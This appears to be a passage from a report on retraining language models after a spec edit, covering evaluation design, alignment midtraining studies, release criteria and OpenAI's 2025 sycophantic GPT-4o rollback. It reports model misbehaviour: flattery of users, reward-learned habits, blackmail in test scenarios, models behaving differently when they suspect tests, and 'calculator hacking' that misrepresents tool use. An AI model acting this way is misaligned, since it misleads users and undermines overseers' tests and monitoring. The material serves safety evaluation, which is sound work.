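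Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written what:

| Human judgment | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Response is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The 3-point safety gain in the controlled pair is probably real. On the reviewers' full 0-to-3 scale, the average rose by 0.06, or 4.9 standard errors. Three to five people rated each pair of responses, so the ratings aren't independent. Even if everyone rating the same response had agreed perfectly, the gain would still be about 2.2 standard errors.

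This is strong evidence that the new training did what OpenAI intended, but much weaker evidence about side effects, because every prompt concerned safety. Yuan and colleagues report no results for coding, factual accuracy or the tone of ordinary conversations. The experiment also changed the supervised examples and the reward together, so we can't tell which caused the small loss on illicit requests. With only one model of each kind, some of the smaller differences could come from the random seed.

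#### Why the production pair can't isolate the edit

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. On the automated tests, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining data, other post-training data and general ability.

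In the controlled pair, with everything else held constant, the new training left safety on malicious prompts about the same, so it would be a mistake to credit the edit with the whole 10 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better, which could explain some of the difference. A better ability to recognize malicious requests could explain it too, and the production comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

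A developer who combines the apology edit with a new model generation will have the same difficulty. If the new model's replies about self-harm are colder, the cause could be the missing apologies or any of the many other changes.

### OpenAI's goblins

A rerun can also preserve a behavior that nobody wrote into the rules. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. No test score or training measurement had shown a problem, and OpenAI began investigating the model's verbal habits because users complained that it was overly familiar in tone.

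The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of them, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was therefore about 78 times the rate for all other responses combined.

OpenAI then compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned them in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they often appeared in the playful writing that the reward was supposed to favor.

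#### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred.

The change between released models was much less even. PC Gamer gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for several personalities:

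| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

That is a 40-fold increase with Nerdy and a 1.6-fold increase with the default. The training measurements and the comparison of releases cover different things, so both can be right, but the comparison suggests that most users saw only a weak version of the habit. It is also a reason to look for side effects of the apology edit first on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

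#### Old responses in new training data

OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the habit. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

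OpenAI describes a loop in which a model learns a habit from a reward, writes responses that show the habit, and passes it on when those responses become supervised training data. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The case doesn't show how much of the habit came through the data, because GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward. A run with the old data but without that reward would have isolated the data's effect. OpenAI's account also gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fixes, so it's unclear how well the fixes worked.

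Still, the loop is a serious problem for the apology edit. If the developer uses the released model to write new training conversations, many of its refusals will contain an apology. These refusals may appear outside the safety data, for example in a coding session where the model declines to write malware.

Deleting every example that contains "sorry" would remove the self-harm replies and apology letters that the model should learn from. OpenAI had a similar problem with mentions of frogs, most of which turned out to be legitimate. It is better to run the grader for the edited criterion over all the training data and replace the hard refusals that fail. But if the data contain 20,000 apologetic hard refusals and the grader misses 10% of them, 2,000 remain.

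### Teaching the spec before post-training

Whether 2,000 old refusals matter depends partly on what the model learned before training on them. In model spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, a developer trains the model on documents about its spec between pretraining and the usual post-training. The documents look like ordinary text rather than chats, and they can explain the reasons for a rule so that the model generalizes from later examples as intended.

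One experiment used documents that linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America. The models then trained on the same examples of preferring cream cheese, and researchers tested whether they had learned the broader value. For the apology edit, the documents could explain that apologies sound insincere in hard refusals but comfort people in distress, an explanation that examples of plain refusals can't convey on their own.

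*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) cites work showing that models can learn poorly from text that contains negations. In the documents, "Claude declines in one plain sentence" may therefore work better than "Claude does not apologize".

#### Evidence that it helps

Baines and colleagues reproduced several of Li and colleagues' results. They measured how often Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in scenarios like the blackmail test. The original model did so 67% of the time. Supervised training on good examples lowered this to 48%, and adding spec documents first lowered it to 3%, as measured on Li and colleagues' released models.

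Their reproduction of the cream cheese experiment was less convincing. They tested whether the documents and the later examples had a combined effect beyond what each had alone. Across six models and two values, they found a clear combined effect in six of the twelve cases, a borderline one in one case and none in five.

Other evidence is also mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Anthropic has used these methods, along with other changes, in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Alignment Pretraining* likewise reports that, after identical post-training, a model trained on extra documents about aligned AI showed 9% misalignment,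 compared with 34% for a model without them.

But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, most of the effect disappeared. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behaved well, and another on documents in which they behaved badly. After training on math, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two models behaved about equally well on most realistic tests. The documents described fictional scenarios, not a spec, and the later training included no safety data, so the result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. But it shows that a developer can't assume the effects of early training will survive later training.

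#### How little conflicting data it takes

Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when a few later examples contradict the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on documents saying that the AI follows a fair-allocation charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

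In another version, 164 of the examples (2%) showed the AI violating the charter by choosing the cheapest crew, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The other examples were compatible with either motive, so only those 164 settled the question. A rerun for the apology edit would include many clear examples of the new rule, so 2% of old refusals should do less harm in ordinary chats. The danger is greater in situations with few new examples. If the only hard refusals in the agent data are old ones, they could determine how the model refuses as an agent.

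In the test with Qwen2.5-32B, the spec documents offered some protection. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When 20% did, the model with the documents was back at its original rate of 67%. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples contradicted the spec.

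The model that had switched to cheap crews still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. So, as with warmth, a developer has to test the model's actual replies.

#### Rules without examples

Documents about an edited rule may not be enough to teach it reliably without new examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving examples of two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later training. One model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control that hadn't been trained on documents about the charter. A second model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control. Both models and their controls almost perfectly followed the five clauses that had examples.

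Putting the spec this early also means later edits take more work. The developer has to rewrite the documents and repeat midtraining as well as post-training, or the documents will contradict the new examples. New documents can create the kind of hidden link that Hahm and colleagues found, so the rerun needs the full regression suite even if only one paragraph of the spec changed.

### Patch, merge or rerun

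The three methods can't be ranked from the published results, because those results come from different models and different edits. Yuan and colleagues compared two post-training runs, Chen and colleagues trained existing models further, and Choudhary and colleagues merged small fine-tuned models. A fair comparison would apply the apology edit to the same model in all three ways, with a control for each, and run the same tests on the resulting models.

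Until someone does that, a developer can at least compare what each method leaves to check. With all three methods, the developer can reuse expert labels and test prompts for unedited rules but still has to check the grader on the new model's responses.

| Method | What changes | Which old evidence survives | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch run | The released weights, through a short extra run | Old scores suggest what to expect, but every test needs rerunning | Rare prompts outside the suite; whether the old behavior returns after more training; whether the main recipe teaches the new rule |
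| Merge | The released weights, through a combination of separately trained changes | Tests of each edit show that it worked alone | Interactions between edits in other prompt formats; rare prompts; whether the main recipe teaches the new rules |
| Full rerun | Everything learned in post-training | Findings about the pretrained model still hold; old scores serve only as a baseline | Which changes came from the edit, unless there is a control rerun; habits carried over in old data; repairs missing from the recipe; rare prompts |

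## Deciding whether to release the retrained model

The new model will probably do worse than the old one on a few tests, whichever training method the developer chose. Someone has to decide whether to release it anyway.

### Setting release criteria

The developer can write down in advance what will follow from each kind of result. For the apology edit, the list might include these entries:

| Result | Consequence |
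|---|---|
| Fewer than 95% of hard refusals follow the new rule | Block |
| The tests can't rule out a loss of 2 points in self-harm replies that keep their apology | Block |
| Expert testers find the replies colder, but no score has changed | Investigate |
| One group of tests drops sharply while the average holds steady | Investigate |
| Math gets worse, but by less than 1 point | Accept and record |

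An "investigate" result should hold up the release until someone has explained it. Otherwise, product managers can note a tester's worry and launch on schedule.

The thresholds have to be set before anyone sees the results, because people who have seen them can nearly always find a reason to accept them. A team that has spent months on an update and sees a 2.3-point loss may decide that a loss of 2.5 points is acceptable. If the team has already written down a limit of 2 points, someone has to overrule it openly to release the model.

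The person who decides whether to release the model shouldn't be the one who trained it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan suggests that a developer could make a designated employee responsible for how well models follow the spec. For the apology edit, a product lead might have the authority to accept a small drop in math performance, while only the head of safety could accept colder replies in conversations about self-harm. Known regressions do reach users, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it regarded the rise in unsafe replies in simulated self-harm conversations as real.

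### A borderline result

Suppose the model without apologies meets every criterion except the one about self-harm. On 1,000 prompts, the old model gives an empathetic apology in 960 replies and the new one in 945. The new model dropped the apology on 40 prompts and added it on 25. The net loss is 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.1-point gain to a 3.1-point loss. The loss could be due to chance, but the interval includes a 2-point loss, so the release stays blocked.

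Experts should first read the 40 replies that got worse. If most of them come from conversations with teenagers, there is a serious problem that the average doesn't show, and the developer should retrain. If they have nothing obvious in common, the developer can test more prompts. The developer also has to set the number of extra prompts in the plan in advance, because a team that keeps adding prompts until the interval looks good is more likely to pass by luck.

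Suppose the plan allows one extension with 4,000 new prompts, and the loss on these is 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.9. The model now meets the criterion, but the interval also excludes zero, so the regression is probably real. About one in 90 self-harm replies no longer includes an apology, and the head of safety has to decide whether to accept that.

The decision also depends on how much harm the old model would do during a delay. Its hard refusals sound insincere, which does little harm, so it would make sense to keep it in use while retraining with more self-harm examples. If the edit had stopped the model from giving dangerous medical advice, the same regression might be worth accepting for a while.

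### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a harder version of this decision with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so this was a regression against a rule that hadn't changed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone.

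One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.74. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

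Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the decision to launch a ChatGPT update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions. Users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

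The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test that could have shown whether HH was sycophantic, and it launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

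The rest happened within days:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

### What OpenAI changed afterward

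The missing sycophancy test was the easiest failure to fix. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and there is good evidence that it did. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. By October, OpenAI also had a test set for emotional reliance.

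Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. But GPT-5 was a new model with many other changes, so these results don't show how much the new release tests contributed.

The combination of changes is harder to deal with. OpenAI had already evaluated the combined model, so repeating the same tests wouldn't have helped. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, announced that the company would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and refine its training techniques to steer away from sycophancy. That addresses the faulty change, but neither statement announces a check for interactions between changes. One such check would be to retrain the combined model without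 the thumbs-up reward and compare the two versions.

OpenAI had also overruled its expert testers. It promised to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers.

Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches, because a launch canceled over a tester's doubts may never become public. OpenAI's account of its work on long-running agents describes pausing a new model's internal deployment, but that pause came after actual incidents. The company also still faces commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The announcement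 linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

A developer can turn a hunch about a model into a metric. One user asked the updated GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it said the idea had potential. After the testers' warning, OpenAI could have given HH and its predecessor a few hundred equally bad ideas and counted how often each model praised them.

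### When the model suspects a test

Even a suite with the right tests can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* that OpenAI acknowledges its models can detect tests and get better at it with each generation. Suspecting a test can change a model's behavior, though it doesn't always. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor barely changed. Models can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and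 the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A developer should therefore have less confidence in any offline score than its confidence interval suggests. Adding more prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias. Monitoring after release may not fully make up for this. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that help monitors catch an AI system's misbehavior are weakening.

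### Replaying real conversations

More realistic prompts reduce this problem. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 before its release by replaying recent conversations with it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

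The method also produces forecasts that a developer can check after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior. They froze the forecasts before looking at results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Across these releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true number is 10.

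For disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. But over all 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The method is therefore most useful when an update has changed the model's behavior.

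Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real one, and say they can reduce these differences. Still, a developer relying on this forecast with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released a model that exceeded the limit more than threefold.

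An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but Williams and colleagues established this only in retrospect, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

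Replays might have exposed the flattery in HH, but only if someone had graded the replies for sycophancy or compared them openly with the old model's.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new model first to employees or volunteers, then to a small share of users, and finally to everyone. At each stage, the developer monitors the model's behavior and can stop the release or go back to the old model.

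It's best to keep the old model running for some users during this time. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments. If cold replies about self-harm double in the week after a release, the developer needs to know whether they also doubled for users who still had the old model.

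#### Rare cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If OpenAI gave a new model to 1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT in late 2025, the trial would include about 5,600. That is enough to detect a fairly small change, but it would also expose thousands of vulnerable people to a possible fault.

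The developer also has to look for the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company was monitoring conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress.

#### Slow harms

A trial that lasts a few days can't reveal harm that takes months to develop. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Loneliness might lead people to use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But an A/B test that counts it as a success when users come back each day could favor a model that makes heavy users worse off.

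#### Users who like the fault

Users gave HH better ratings partly because it flattered them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Their complaints may have been justified, since a model can be warm without being sycophantic, but a satisfaction score can't show which of the two qualities users are rating.

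The apology edit could cause the opposite problem. Most users might like shorter replies, while a few people in distress give up on the conversation without rating it. To catch this, the developer would have to grade a sample of real self-harm conversations against the spec.

#### What a rollback restores

Rolling back doesn't necessarily give users a good model. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

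Rolling back the model after a rule edit also restores the old rule. If self-harm replies turn cold, a rollback can restore their warmth within a day or so, but the model will apologize in every hard refusal again. Changing the system prompt is quicker, as OpenAI showed on that Sunday night, but it can have its own side effects and needs testing too.

OpenAI turned the incidents involving its long-running model into new tests, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behavior in real use.

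### What outsiders can verify

Users usually see only the scores that a developer chooses to publish. Chan proposes that developers report a test result for every behavior in the spec or explain why there isn't one. Chan's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex system card, which covers how the model avoids destroying data but doesn't clearly include a test of whether it pauses for approval when it should.

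Chan also wants developers to publish results from real use, list serious violations of the spec and describe which measurements could lead to a rollback. For the apology edit, such a report would give separate scores for hard refusals and self-harm replies, so a reader could see whether one had improved while the other got worse.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking the figures. Chan notes that a developer could misreport its results or make honest mistakes, and that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may not mean much. Pressure to report high scores might also lead developers to write vaguer rules, such as "hard refusals should sound sincere" instead of "hard refusals do not apologize", because vaguer rules are much harder to fail.

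Independent researchers can run some tests themselves. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to see how well outsiders could predict misbehavior without OpenAI's private data. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. With the WildChat estimates, the researchers correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An outsider could probably detect a tenfold increase in a certain kind of failure, but not a 20% increase.

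Laws and government policies require some disclosure. According to Chan, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their model specs to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers may also have to document how well a model follows the spec, but probably only for behaviors related to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. Sycophancy might qualify if it amounted to manipulation, but a rule about apologies in refusals almost certainly wouldn't.
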